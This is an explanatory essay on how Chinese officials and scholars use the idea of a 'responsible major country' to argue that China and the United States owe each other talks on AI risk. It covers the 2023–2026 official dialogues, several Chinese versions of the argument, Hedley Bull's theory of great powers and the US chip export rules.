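# Great-power responsibility as a Chinese argument for US–China talks on AI risk

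## The term "responsible major country" and the US–China AI talks in outline

"Responsible major country" (负责任大国, *fuzeren daguo*) is the Chinese government's term for a powerful state that accepts duties towards the international order. China has described itself in roughly these words since the late 1990s, usually when discussing finance, peacekeeping, health or climate. More recently, Chinese officials and scholars have applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that China and the United States lead the world in AI, that this gives them duties smaller states do not have, and that the two governments therefore have to talk to each other about the risks. President Xi Jinping made a brief version of this argument at the White House on 24 September 2026, when he said that China and the United States have "both the capability and responsibility" to steer AI towards good ends,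 according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

### A word with several translations

*Daguo* joins the characters for "big" and "country", and no English term matches it exactly. The official translation is "major country". Glaser and Szalwinski (2013), in *Major Country Diplomacy with Chinese Characteristics*, point out that "great power" is equally possible and perhaps more accurate, given Beijing's aspirations. In official English, Xi's "new type of great power relations" later became a "new type of relationship among major powers", though the Chinese did not change. The state magazine Beijing Review (2007) used "responsible big nation". Nordin and Smith, in *China's Rise and "Responsibility" in the 21st Century*, give "responsible power", "responsible great power" and "responsible major country" as versions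 of a single Chinese phrase. These translations express the same idea and differ mostly in tone: "great power" recalls European rivalries and spheres of influence, while "major country" suggests size.

In Chinese official usage, "hegemony" means one state dominating others or imposing rules on them, and it is always a term of blame. Decoding China's *Responsible*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political vocabulary, quotes Xi as saying at the Boao Forum in April 2021 that the world needs "justice, not hegemony" and that big countries should act with a sense of responsibility befitting their status. A 2018 commentary in the state newspaper China Daily likewise said that China's responsibility should match its standing in the world and that a strong China "will not seek hegemony". In this usage, "major country" describes a state's rank and "hegemon" describes its behavior, so China can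 decline to be a hegemon even though it cannot really avoid being a major country.

The Chinese word for responsibility, *zeren*, also has a link to rank. Nordin and Smith break it into a character for duty and a character for serving in a position, so it means something like the duty attached to a post. The political scientist Gerald Chan argues in Zhang and Austin's volume *Power and Responsibility in Chinese Foreign Policy* (2001) that, in Chinese tradition, a person's responsibility depends on their place in a hierarchy of power. Etymology shouldn't be given too much weight, and Nordin and Smith themselves find the Chinese and Western meanings strikingly similar. But the link to rank helps explain why Chinese speakers move so quickly from describing "major countries in AI" to saying what those countries ought to do. The phrase is Xi's, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating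 new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

### From the renminbi to "major-country diplomacy"

In the first three decades of the People's Republic, international responsibility mostly meant support for revolutionary movements and poor countries. Under Deng Xiaoping, China came to see its own development as its contribution to the world. Chen, in *International Responsibility and China's Foreign Policy*, dates the next change to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate in July 1997, and currencies fell across the region, but China did not devalue the renminbi. *Pro-Active Policies by China in Response to Asian Financial Crisis*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents this as a costly decision taken "with a high sense of responsibility", and adds that China gave Thailand and other Asian countries more than $4 billion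 in aid. This is the government's favourable account of its own conduct, and a steady currency also suited China, which fits Chen's view that states take on international responsibilities largely out of their own interests.

Chen sorts China's responsibilities into four sets. As a large developing country, China must look after its own people, and as an ordinary sovereign state, it must keep its treaties. It has additional duties as a great power, and special ones as a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Chen draws on Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, for the great-power duties. Bull held that great powers should manage their relations with one another and use their power to give international society some direction. The argument for AI talks belongs with the great-power duties because it rests on what China and the United States can do in AI, rather than on a treaty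 or a UN seat.

The best-known American contribution came on 21 September 2005, when Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, spoke to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the United States had spent decades drawing China into international institutions and had succeeded, and should now urge China "to become a responsible stakeholder in that system". According to Zoellick (2005), *Whither China*, all nations use diplomacy to promote their interests, but responsible stakeholders also recognise that the international system sustains their prosperity, and they work to sustain it in turn. His long list of requests to China included enforcing intellectual property rights, explaining its military spending, helping to halt the spread of nuclear weapons, and taking some responsibility for the crisis in Sudan, where it obtained oil. Chinese interpreters struggled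 with the phrase because they could find no nuanced equivalent for "stakeholder", according to the National Committee's *Robert Zoellick's Responsible Stakeholder Speech*.

The idea of a "responsible China" seems to predate Zoellick, although Beijing Review credited him with it. By Chen's account, Beijing had taken up the idea about seven years earlier, and the Chinese scholar Xia Liping published an article entitled "China: A Responsible Great Power" in 2001. Zoellick made it a subject of argument between the two countries, which meant different things by it. For Zoellick, a responsible China upheld the existing rules. Nordin and Smith contrast this with a second view, in which China acts responsibly when it challenges unfair rules and promotes a fairer system. An older and more modest Chinese answer was that China should handle its own affairs effectively, which Wu Jianmin, a former ambassador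 to France cited by Beijing Review, listed first. Some Chinese writers distrusted the request for China to be responsible, and that suspicion has returned in the debate over AI.

Chinese officials were slow to claim the larger role. In 2010 Dai Bingguo, then the state councillor who handled foreign policy, wrote that China would "never seek leadership". A 2011 government white paper promised that China would shoulder more responsibilities as its strength grew, but did not suggest that the time had come. The tone changed in June 2013, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a speech at Tsinghua University on "major country diplomacy with Chinese characteristics". He said China was ready to "undertake its due responsibilities". Glaser and Szalwinski read the speech as official acknowledgement that the world now expected more of China, though they note that much of it was old doctrine, including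 opposition to hegemony and respect for sovereignty. Xi adopted the phrase "major country diplomacy" at a central conference on foreign affairs in November 2014, as China-US Focus (2016) reported. In January 2024 Wang wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's flagship journal, that China "has become a responsible major country", a line China Daily (2024) later quoted.

### Who speaks for China, and how far

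Chinese statements about AI come from quite different kinds of speaker, and it is easy to take a professor's suggestion for a government's offer.

Xi's remarks are the best evidence of policy. They usually reach the public through Xinhua's readouts, which are the Chinese government's version of a meeting. A readout is good evidence of what Beijing wants on record and weaker evidence of what the other side accepted. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, for instance, includes Xi's remarks on AI but no reply from President Donald Trump on the subject. The evidence is much firmer when both governments publish the same point. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, though their wording differed. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according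 to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI".

Foreign Ministry spokespeople also state official policy, though they rarely go beyond set phrases. *People's Daily* is the Communist Party's newspaper, and Glaser and Szalwinski rank it as more authoritative than *Global Times*, another party-run paper. Commentaries in *People's Daily* and from Xinhua show which themes the leadership is content to see circulated, but they don't commit the government to anything. Just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, *People's Daily* named AI safety, alongside climate change, as a challenge that China and the United States share. This suggests that the leadership approved of talks on the subject, but it doesn't show what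 China would offer in them.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a state think tank and one of the country's oldest on foreign policy. Its essays are probably closer to official thinking than those of university scholars, but they are still analysis. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China, groups CICIR's essay on the May summit with work by academics at Tsinghua and Fudan universities. It cautions that none of this work reflects official policy, though all of it helps to shape the domestic debate.

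Still, the scholars do have access to government. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has run a joint project on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American officer, started it. The project is a Track II dialogue, in which scholars and former officials talk but do not negotiate for their governments. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu 2024) reports that the two teams held two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst, and agreed on the meaning of 25 terms. The teams also invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Officials therefore hear what these scholars think, but it is harder to tell whether they act on it. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, published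 an article calling for communication mechanisms for AI incidents, and four months later the two governments agreed to create one. But Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had pressed for the channel in the meetings before the summit, and Xiao's article does not prove that the idea came from the Chinese side.

### The official talks

- November 2023, Woodside, California: Xi and President Joe Biden agree to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
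- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the dialogue's first meeting.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Xi and Biden affirm that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- November 2024 to May 2026: no formal talks on AI risk take place, although both governments promise cooperation on AI after Xi and Trump meet in Busan in 2025.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Xi and Trump agree to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry announces on 19 May.
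- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: the two sides agree to establish the dialogue, set its next exchange for November, and add a channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety risks, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which has no word on whether the November exchange took place.

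Geneva is the only one of these meetings that brought officials together specifically to discuss AI, and it produced no joint statement, project or rules. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article of May 2026, gives the fullest comparison of the two sides' accounts. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The United States objected to the misuse of AI, "including by China", while China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, including export controls on chips. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in global rules, which the United States did not endorse.

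The choice of delegations is perhaps more telling. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, which included senior officials who work on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the ministries and agencies that deal with technology. Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing treated the dialogue largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks in the past. It infers this from the make-up of the delegations, but the conclusion fits the language of responsibility fairly well, since Bull also thought great powers should begin by managing their relations with each other.

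### What "AI risk" means here

The official texts never define AI risk. The September agreement refers only to "risks and benefits", and Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the new channel. The surrounding statements suggest four concerns. Bessent has mostly talked about misuse by non-state actors, and wants a protocol that keeps powerful models out of their hands. Xiao worries about accidents, and warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. The third concern is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an advanced system. CICIR fears that such a failure could spread into nuclear, biological and financial security, and Xi's repeated demand that AI stay under human control covers at least this concern. The fourth and most sensitive is military use, above all in nuclear command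 and control. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) that a complete ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to look for red lines both can accept and, in military matters generally, to build on principles they already share before attempting technical cooperation.

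## The view that the two leading AI states have special duties

### What Xi said at the White House

Xi spent only two sentences on AI in his White House welcome speech, but they are still the most authoritative version of the argument. Xinhua published the speech in full in Chinese and English. In the Chinese text, *习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞（全文）* (2026), Xi calls both countries *rengong zhineng daguo*, "major countries in artificial intelligence", and says they have the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and keep it in check. The official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), translates *daguo* as "leading nations", so an English reader misses the link to Beijing's other statements about major countries. Xinhua's Russian report, *Китай и США имеют еще больше причин для сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), uses stronger wording than either, describing the two countries as "able and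 obliged" to manage AI. That is probably a translator's choice, since the Chinese word *zeren* ("responsibility") is a little looser than an obligation to do a particular thing.

Xi also stopped short of saying that the two governments must talk. The responsibility in his speech is to manage AI for good, keep it under human control and make it serve people's well-being. Later that morning, he told Trump that the two sides "can" continue their dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese readout, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026). Shortly before he turned to AI, Xi said that cooperation between China and the United States may not solve every problem in the world, but many problems would be hard to solve without it. Combined with a responsibility for AI, that remark leads fairly naturally to talks.

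Trump also supported talks, but for a different reason. According to Li and Yan, he replied that AI matters to the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep up their dialogue on it. In Xinhua's Chinese version, he called both countries *daguo* but didn't tie the word to any duty. Someone could accept everything he said without believing that great powers have special responsibilities.

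Chinese writers treat AI as one application of a much more general claim about the duties of major countries. Jin Jiaxu wrote a commentary on the visit for Xinhua's website, which the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences reposted as *探索一条大国正确相处的新路* (2026). Jin credits Xi with the view that the two countries should show *daguo dandang*, a major country's readiness to take on its responsibilities. The commentary never mentions AI. Gao Fei, president of the China Foreign Affairs University, uses the same phrase. In *以建设性战略稳定构建新时代中美关系* (2026), Gao lists AI with climate change and public health among the problems on which the two countries share a responsibility to the world.

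### Fu Ying's essay and its date

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who helped to start the Tsinghua–Brookings talks, makes the case about AI at much greater length in her essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. Most of the essay discusses *The Age of AI* (2021), a book by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. She takes from it a comparison with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build weapons that could destroy humanity, and they agreed on arms control and ways to verify it only after years of argument and negotiation. AI has no such framework, and one would be harder to build, because making a missile leaves physical traces while anyone with a networked computer can develop software. Kissinger and his co-authors therefore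 wanted the US and Chinese governments to start talking about AI and cyber weapons even if they did not trust each other. They thought the two sides would at least learn to use words in the same way and know each other's red lines.

Fu writes that China and the United States bear a heavy share of responsibility because their choices will shape where AI goes. She argues that neither can monopolize technological progress and that AI's prospects improve if they work in complementary ways. If cooperation fails, she writes, both suffer and "humanity will pay the price".

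Fu complains that "the sitting U.S. administration" obstructs China's technology and has shown little willingness to discuss AI governance with Beijing. Her essay appeared when Trump was president, in the Autumn 2025 issue (No. 32) of *Horizons*, the magazine of the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, but she probably wrote this part in mid-2023, about Biden's administration. The complaint comes directly after a sentence whose "more recently" refers to May 2023. Fu also describes the European Union as still "advancing" its AI Act, which became law in 2024, and takes her figures on joint research from an index published in 2022. The last part of the essay is clearly later, since it cites a Chinese safety framework of September 2025. It also mentions China's bilateral AI dialogues with the United States and others, which seems inconsistent with the earlier complaint.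 The complaint is therefore poor evidence about Trump's policy, and it became outdated as a description of Biden's when he agreed to an AI dialogue in November 2023.

Fu had already made the argument to Kissinger and Schmidt in person at a forum in Beijing in November 2019, and her center published her notes as *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (2020). Several sentences in the later essay come almost unchanged from these remarks, but some of the claims differ. In 2019 Fu said the United States was leading in AI innovation and China was following; in the essay, recalling the same occasion, she calls them "the two foremost nations in AI development". In 2019 she described the duty as thinking ahead about the future and about what needed doing, while in the essay it is a responsibility for governance. She also first said that the general progress of AI would suffer if the two countries stopped working together,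 and only later that humanity would.

### Two other versions

The boldest claim came from a group at the Institute of American Studies of CICIR, the state think tank. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the group contends that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to move the world towards an effective system of AI governance. It cites Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a sign of how fast capabilities are growing. The claim appears in *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), a long essay on how the two countries can coexist, which came out on 13 May 2026, the day Trump landed in Beijing. Shi, a reporter at the *South China Morning Post*, notes that the essay proposed "constructive strategic stability" as the way to manage the rivalry. Xi and Trump adopted nearly the same phrase at the summit, so the group presumably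 knew the official line.

Xin Ping, a commentator who writes regularly for Chinese state media, had published a milder version soon after the Xi–Biden summit of November 2023. It appeared as a guest opinion, with a note that it did not necessarily reflect Xinhua's position. In *China, U.S. share responsibility to cooperate on AI*, Xin argues that the two countries have two responsibilities because of their large economies, research and markets. They should combine their resources to speed up AI and revive the world economy, and they should take the lead in writing rules on matters such as data security, privacy and ethics, which others could then accept. Later versions of the argument largely omit speeding up AI, but Xin's article shows that Chinese writers don't always mean caution when they speak of responsibility for AI.

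### The argument in steps

None of these texts sets out the whole argument in order. Put together, and with the gaps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI can do serious harm across borders.
2. China and the United States lead the world in AI, so they can do more than other states to reduce the danger, and their own systems create more of it.
3. States that can do most about a serious danger, or that do most to create it, have a greater duty to reduce it.
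4. Neither country can reduce the danger enough without the other.
5. The two cannot act together unless their governments talk.
6. So the two governments have a special duty to talk to each other about AI risk.

The claim about cross-border harm seems the safest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gives two examples in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection of articles by her center. AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks easier, and it may let small groups do biological work that once needed an advanced state laboratory. Both dangers extend beyond the country where the AI system came from.

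The moral claim that power or causing a danger brings a greater duty gets much less defense than it should. Chinese writers mostly rely on the word *daguo* (major country), moving straight from calling a country major to saying what it owes. Most people would probably accept some version of the claim anyway. A strong swimmer has more reason than a weak one to rescue a drowning child, and whoever pushed the child in has even more reason.

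The argument for talks depends mostly on the claim that neither country can manage AI risk alone. Otherwise, each government could fulfill its duty at home without talking to the other. There is decent evidence for this claim on misuse. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, small models in the Qwen series, from the Chinese company Alibaba, perform about as well as the leading models of a year earlier and can run on an iPhone. If that holds, a safeguard that binds only American companies provides about a year of protection before a comparable model can run on a phone. China likewise can't do much about a dangerous model that an American company releases.

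Two states can sometimes act together without talks, each restraining itself while watching what the other does. That worked tolerably well for things that satellites could photograph. It should work less well for software, which is the point Fu took from Kissinger and his co-authors.

### Four grounds for the duty

The steps above combine several distinct reasons. Chinese writers argue that the two countries have the capacity to act, that they are the source of the risk, that they can get other states to join them, and that third countries suffer if the two fall out. These reasons support somewhat different duties, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

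Xi based these duties on capacity, putting "capability" and "responsibility" side by side. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague, argues in the same collection that the responsibilities come from what the two countries can do in innovation, industry and international influence. He denies that he is proposing a "G2", a world run by two states. Capacity most naturally supports a duty to be useful, and above all to share the benefits of AI. Sun and He (2024), in *Plugging the intelligence gap*, presented China as a "responsible major developing country" that wants all nations to share in the results. In a 2026 interview with Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, the Chinese scholar Xue Lan likewise said, in an exchange about the Global South, that China was taking on responsibilities in line with its level of technology. But China can train engineers in Kenya or give away a model without consulting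 the United States, so capacity leads to talks only when a task needs both countries.

Xiao comes closest to treating the two countries as the source of the risk. She writes that decisions in Beijing and Washington will shape the "global risk environment" around advanced AI. This supports restraint more directly than anything else on the list, because a state that is causing harm has to stop whether or not the other state agrees to talks. The Chinese government accepted a similar principle for military AI in its *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023), which asks all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using it.

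It's an awkward ground for both governments, because it places the most blame on the state that leads in AI. At the White House, Xi did not describe either country's industry as a danger. Some Chinese observers do apply the idea to the United States. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports their view that if Washington really fears its most advanced models, it should regulate them at home before it asks others for anything. That is fair, but it also applies to Chinese companies as their models catch up, and it gives neither country a reason to wait for the other.

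CICIR uses the term convening power for the ability to get other countries to follow, and Xin has the same ability in mind when he wants AI's "pioneers" to write rules that the rest of the world can adopt. It supports a duty to set an example as well as a duty to talk. Sun, for instance, hopes that other nuclear powers will adopt the principle of human control that Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima. He also says that no effective framework can work without both countries, which is a more careful claim than CICIR's. CICIR's claim that only these two countries can get anything started is much harder to show, and it doesn't follow from Sun's, because a framework that needs both countries may need others too.

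The remaining reason for special duties is that a rift between the two countries would harm everyone else. Xin fears a world of rival AI blocs. Gao points out that the two produce more than a third of the world's output and account for about a fifth of its trade in goods, so a clash between them would disrupt supply chains and could cause energy and food crises elsewhere. His figures concern conflict in general, while Xiao's warning that malfunctions could be mistaken for attacks is more relevant to AI. This reason supports a fairly specific duty to talk, because the obvious remedy is a way for each side to tell the other quickly what happened. It offers little guidance on how far either country should restrain its own companies, and even less on sharing benefits.

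The danger of a falling-out and the need for joint leadership directly support a duty to talk. The other two reasons, the countries' capacity and their part in causing the risk, mainly support steps each could start immediately on its own.

### Special responsibilities in international theory

In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull set three conditions for being a great power. There must be at least two powers of comparable status, they must be in the front rank of military strength, and other states, as well as their own leaders and peoples, must recognize them as having special rights and duties. For Bull, a state that dominates its neighbors by force and accepts no duties to them, such as Nazi Germany, does not qualify, however strong it is.

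The recognition condition is a problem for the Chinese argument. Xi goes from capability to responsibility in a single sentence, but Bull thought others also had to accept a great power's role. No AI treaty gives China and the United States a special role, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. Bull would probably have found the content of the argument familiar, though. He wanted great powers to avoid and control crises with one another, and to adjust their policies in light of their responsibility for the wider order. These duties fit the argument's fear of a falling-out very well, and also its call for restraint. They have less to do with sharing benefits, although Bull did think great powers had to meet some of the demands for a more just world if others were to tolerate them.

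Bull published "The Great Irresponsibles?" in 1980, when détente had collapsed and Soviet troops had been in Afghanistan for a few months. He judged that the United States and the Soviet Union were no longer acting as responsible managers of world affairs. He still held that they had special duties, and he criticized both for failing to meet them. Anyone who accepts the Chinese argument about AI must also accept that it can be used to criticize Beijing as well as Washington.

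Mlada Bukovansky and five co-authors took the subject up again in *Special Responsibilities* (2012), with studies of nuclear weapons, climate change and global finance. They see special responsibilities as a practical response to the fact that states are equal in law but very unequal in power, since some large problems never get managed if every state has identical duties. They argue that states dispute who should hold these responsibilities and that the answer varies by problem, so a state may have one in finance but none in climate. A state can't assign itself a special responsibility, because the role depends on others accepting it. Whether such duties fit with Beijing's own defense of sovereign equality is a separate question.

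Two of their cases offer different models for AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a closed list of nuclear-weapon states, limited to those that had exploded a device before 1967, and all other parties must forgo nuclear weapons. The UN climate convention of 1992 works more like a sliding scale, at least in principle. All its parties have "common but differentiated responsibilities", which vary with how much each has contributed to the problem and what each is able to do about it. These criteria match two of the Chinese grounds for special duties, causing the risk and being able to act. Whether AI duties should fall on two listed states or on all states to varying degrees depends partly on how far ahead the two are.

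### How much of AI the two countries hold

Judged by the quality of their AI models, the two leading countries are the United States and China. Asia Society found that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American models of the time, at about a tenth of the price. It was arguing that no country will win the AI race outright, so it had some reason to stress how close the race is. The bank JPMorganChase puts the United States ahead in the most advanced models and in computing, but also calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". It credits China with cheap models, plentiful engineers and energy, and control over parts of the hardware supply chain.

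Computing power gives a very different picture. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI, Chinese companies around 10 percent, and everybody else about 20 percent. On this measure the United States is far ahead, and China is closer to the best-equipped of the other countries than to the United States.

The claim that China and the United States both have an indispensable capacity is about right for preventing misuse but overstated for controlling the pace of frontier development. The United States has most of the chips, so it has most of the capacity to slow the training of the very largest models. If duties follow capacity, that duty is mostly American too, and China's claim to an equal part in it is weak. But keeping capable models away from terrorists and criminals depends nearly as much on Chinese models as on American ones, since a criminal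 can use whichever is easier to get and gains very little from a small lead in quality.

### Britain as a test case

Britain is a useful third state on which to test the grounds for special duties. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is based in London, though an American company owns it. The British government also has its own institute for testing advanced models.

If duty depends on capacity, Britain plainly has some. It can test models, pay for safety research and help poorer countries to use AI. The United States and China hold four-fifths of computing power, and Britain holds only a small part of the rest, so it can do less and owes less. There is no natural line between the second-ranked country and the third at which the duty stops.

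Responsibility for causing the risk works a bit differently. Most of the danger probably comes from the countries that build the most systems, so Britain's overall share is small. But if a single laboratory releases a model able to help with a biological weapon, the harm to the victims is the same whether its country has ten percent of the world's chips or one percent. Any state whose companies can build such a model therefore has the full duty not to release it, whatever the size of its industry.

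The first AI Safety Summit counts against CICIR's claim that only the United States and China can bring other countries together. Britain, a middle-sized state, held the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States, China and European countries agreed there to tackle the risks of AI together. Xin himself praises the meeting a few paragraphs before he gives the responsibility for leadership to the two largest powers. The summit also supports Sun's claim that nothing works without the two countries, because Britain could not have made either of them keep a promise and the meeting would have mattered much less without them.

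The danger of a falling-out is the only one of these grounds that doesn't apply to Britain even to a lesser degree, because it concerns the relationship between the United States and China in particular. It would be a pity if Britain and China stopped speaking about AI, but third countries would not have to choose between a British bloc and a Chinese one, and a misread accident would be less likely to bring the world's two strongest states into conflict than if the United States and China stopped speaking.

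Every state with a serious AI industry has duties to share benefits and show restraint, and these duties mostly grow with the state's capabilities. The duty to talk to each other belongs specifically to China and the United States. Official Chinese language is compatible with this view, perhaps more so than CICIR's. The 2023 initiative addresses all countries and "especially" the major ones, which implies a difference of degree. In July 2026, Xi said at the World AI Conference that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance, as Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) reported. Two months later, at the White House, he spoke of two countries and their responsibility. These positions are consistent if the special duty he claims for the two countries is mainly a duty to deal with each other, and not a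 right to decide for everyone else.

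## The view that the duty holds only on equal and open terms

Some Chinese writers accept that China and the United States have special duties over AI, but only if Washington treats China as an equal and the two countries leave room for everyone else. Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, sets out both conditions in one short article.

### Cai Cuihong's three principles

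China Daily printed Cai's article on 15 May 2026, the last day of Trump's visit to Beijing, with a note that it did not necessarily reflect the newspaper's views. On the same page, in *Substantial ballast* (2026), Jin Zhen of Renmin University argued that major powers should take on more responsibility as global problems grow more complicated, and attached no conditions. In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), Cai also calls safe foundations for AI "global responsibilities shared by China and the United States", but adds that China will not be "folded passively" into rules that the United States alone defines.

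Cai starts from the idea that the harder each country tries to make itself safe by getting ahead in AI, the less safe both may become. She calls this a paradox, known in international relations as a security dilemma. Her remedy is "guardrails", meaning risk alerts, incident reports, compatible technical standards, crisis communication and limits on the most dangerous uses. She wants the guardrails to rest on reciprocity, boundaries and openness.

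Under reciprocity, the two governments would compare how they classify risks, report accidents, test models and detect deepfakes. Cai would accept common test formats and a shared vocabulary, but not an arrangement in which one country writes the standards and the other submits to inspection. She would also rule out treating American test results as an international standard, or using safety testing as a pretext for intrusive audits of a company's training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

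She has some reason to worry. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts a statement that sounds a lot like one country writing the standards: in May 2026 Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

Reciprocity could mean that both sides open their laboratories to inspection or that both keep them closed, and Cai seems to prefer the second. Closed laboratories wouldn't hinder a hotline or an exchange of testing methods, but they would be a serious problem for any agreement to hold back dangerous models, because each government would want some way to check what the other's companies were doing. Cai doesn't say whether she would accept inspections that applied equally to both sides.

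Cai wants boundaries on what the talks cover. She would include cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control over autonomous systems, the protection of critical infrastructure, and red lines for AI in nuclear command. She doesn't want security to become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talented people.

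Open-source models are the awkward item because anyone can download one and run it without the developer's supervision, which makes them useful to a poor country's hospital and also to a criminal. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) cites press reports that the two governments were considering three risks before the summit, including large attacks by non-state actors using open-source frontier models. A boundary that kept open models out of the talks altogether would remove a good part of the agenda. Cai's milder wording leaves room for narrow limits on the few models that would give real help to an attacker, though she doesn't propose any.

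The requirement of openness concerns countries other than the United States and China. Cai writes that AI governance cannot become "a closed club of a few technological powers". She gives roles to the United Nations, the international bodies for telecommunications and technical standards, and BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which both include China but not the United States. She also says that countries in the Global South should help make the rules, and that the leading AI countries should help them get computing power, data, trained people and infrastructure.

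### Equal treatment and American restrictions

People's Daily Online (2026), the party newspaper's website, put the demand for equal treatment more sharply in an article of 25 June. The experts it interviewed said cooperation on AI reflects "the responsibility of major countries", and two of them accused Americans of obstructing it. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University thought lobbyists were disparaging Chinese AI to push Washington towards tougher sanctions and protect American firms' market share. Li Yan of CICIR, the state think tank, said some Americans were stretching the idea of national security to justify containing China and rally allies against it.

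The article's language is stronger than its examples support. A lobbying group, Build American AI, had hired influencers to promote American AI and portray China's as a threat. Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of obtaining its data illegally. Several members of Congress had introduced a bill to restrict cooperation with Chinese research institutions. These actions may well damage relations, but the administration, which had just agreed to hold talks, took none of them.

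The administration's actions in the autumn are better examples. In October it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and China's commerce ministry voiced "resolute opposition", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That order is fairly easy to defend, since any government may choose what software its own offices use. The November chip rule reaches much further.

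The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a Malaysian data center, for example. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains how the new rule closes that gap. Suppliers need an American license for advanced chips they know will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million points on the US government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work across sites. Data centers that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

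The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion to China. Buyers with an American parent company can qualify for an exemption.

The Commerce Department issued the rule on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called it "typical economic coercion" and contrary to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported.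 Neither Guo nor the commerce ministry identified a specific promise that the rule broke. In May the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion" in Beijing, though Trump gave two different answers about whether they had come up.

The Chinese objection can stand even without a broken promise. Washington asks China to share responsibility for keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, but it also tries to hold back Chinese AI companies in general. To many Chinese writers, Washington seems to be sharing the burdens of leadership while keeping the benefits for itself. The objection also has some force if a country's duties depend on its capacity, since a country with fewer chips has less computing power to share.

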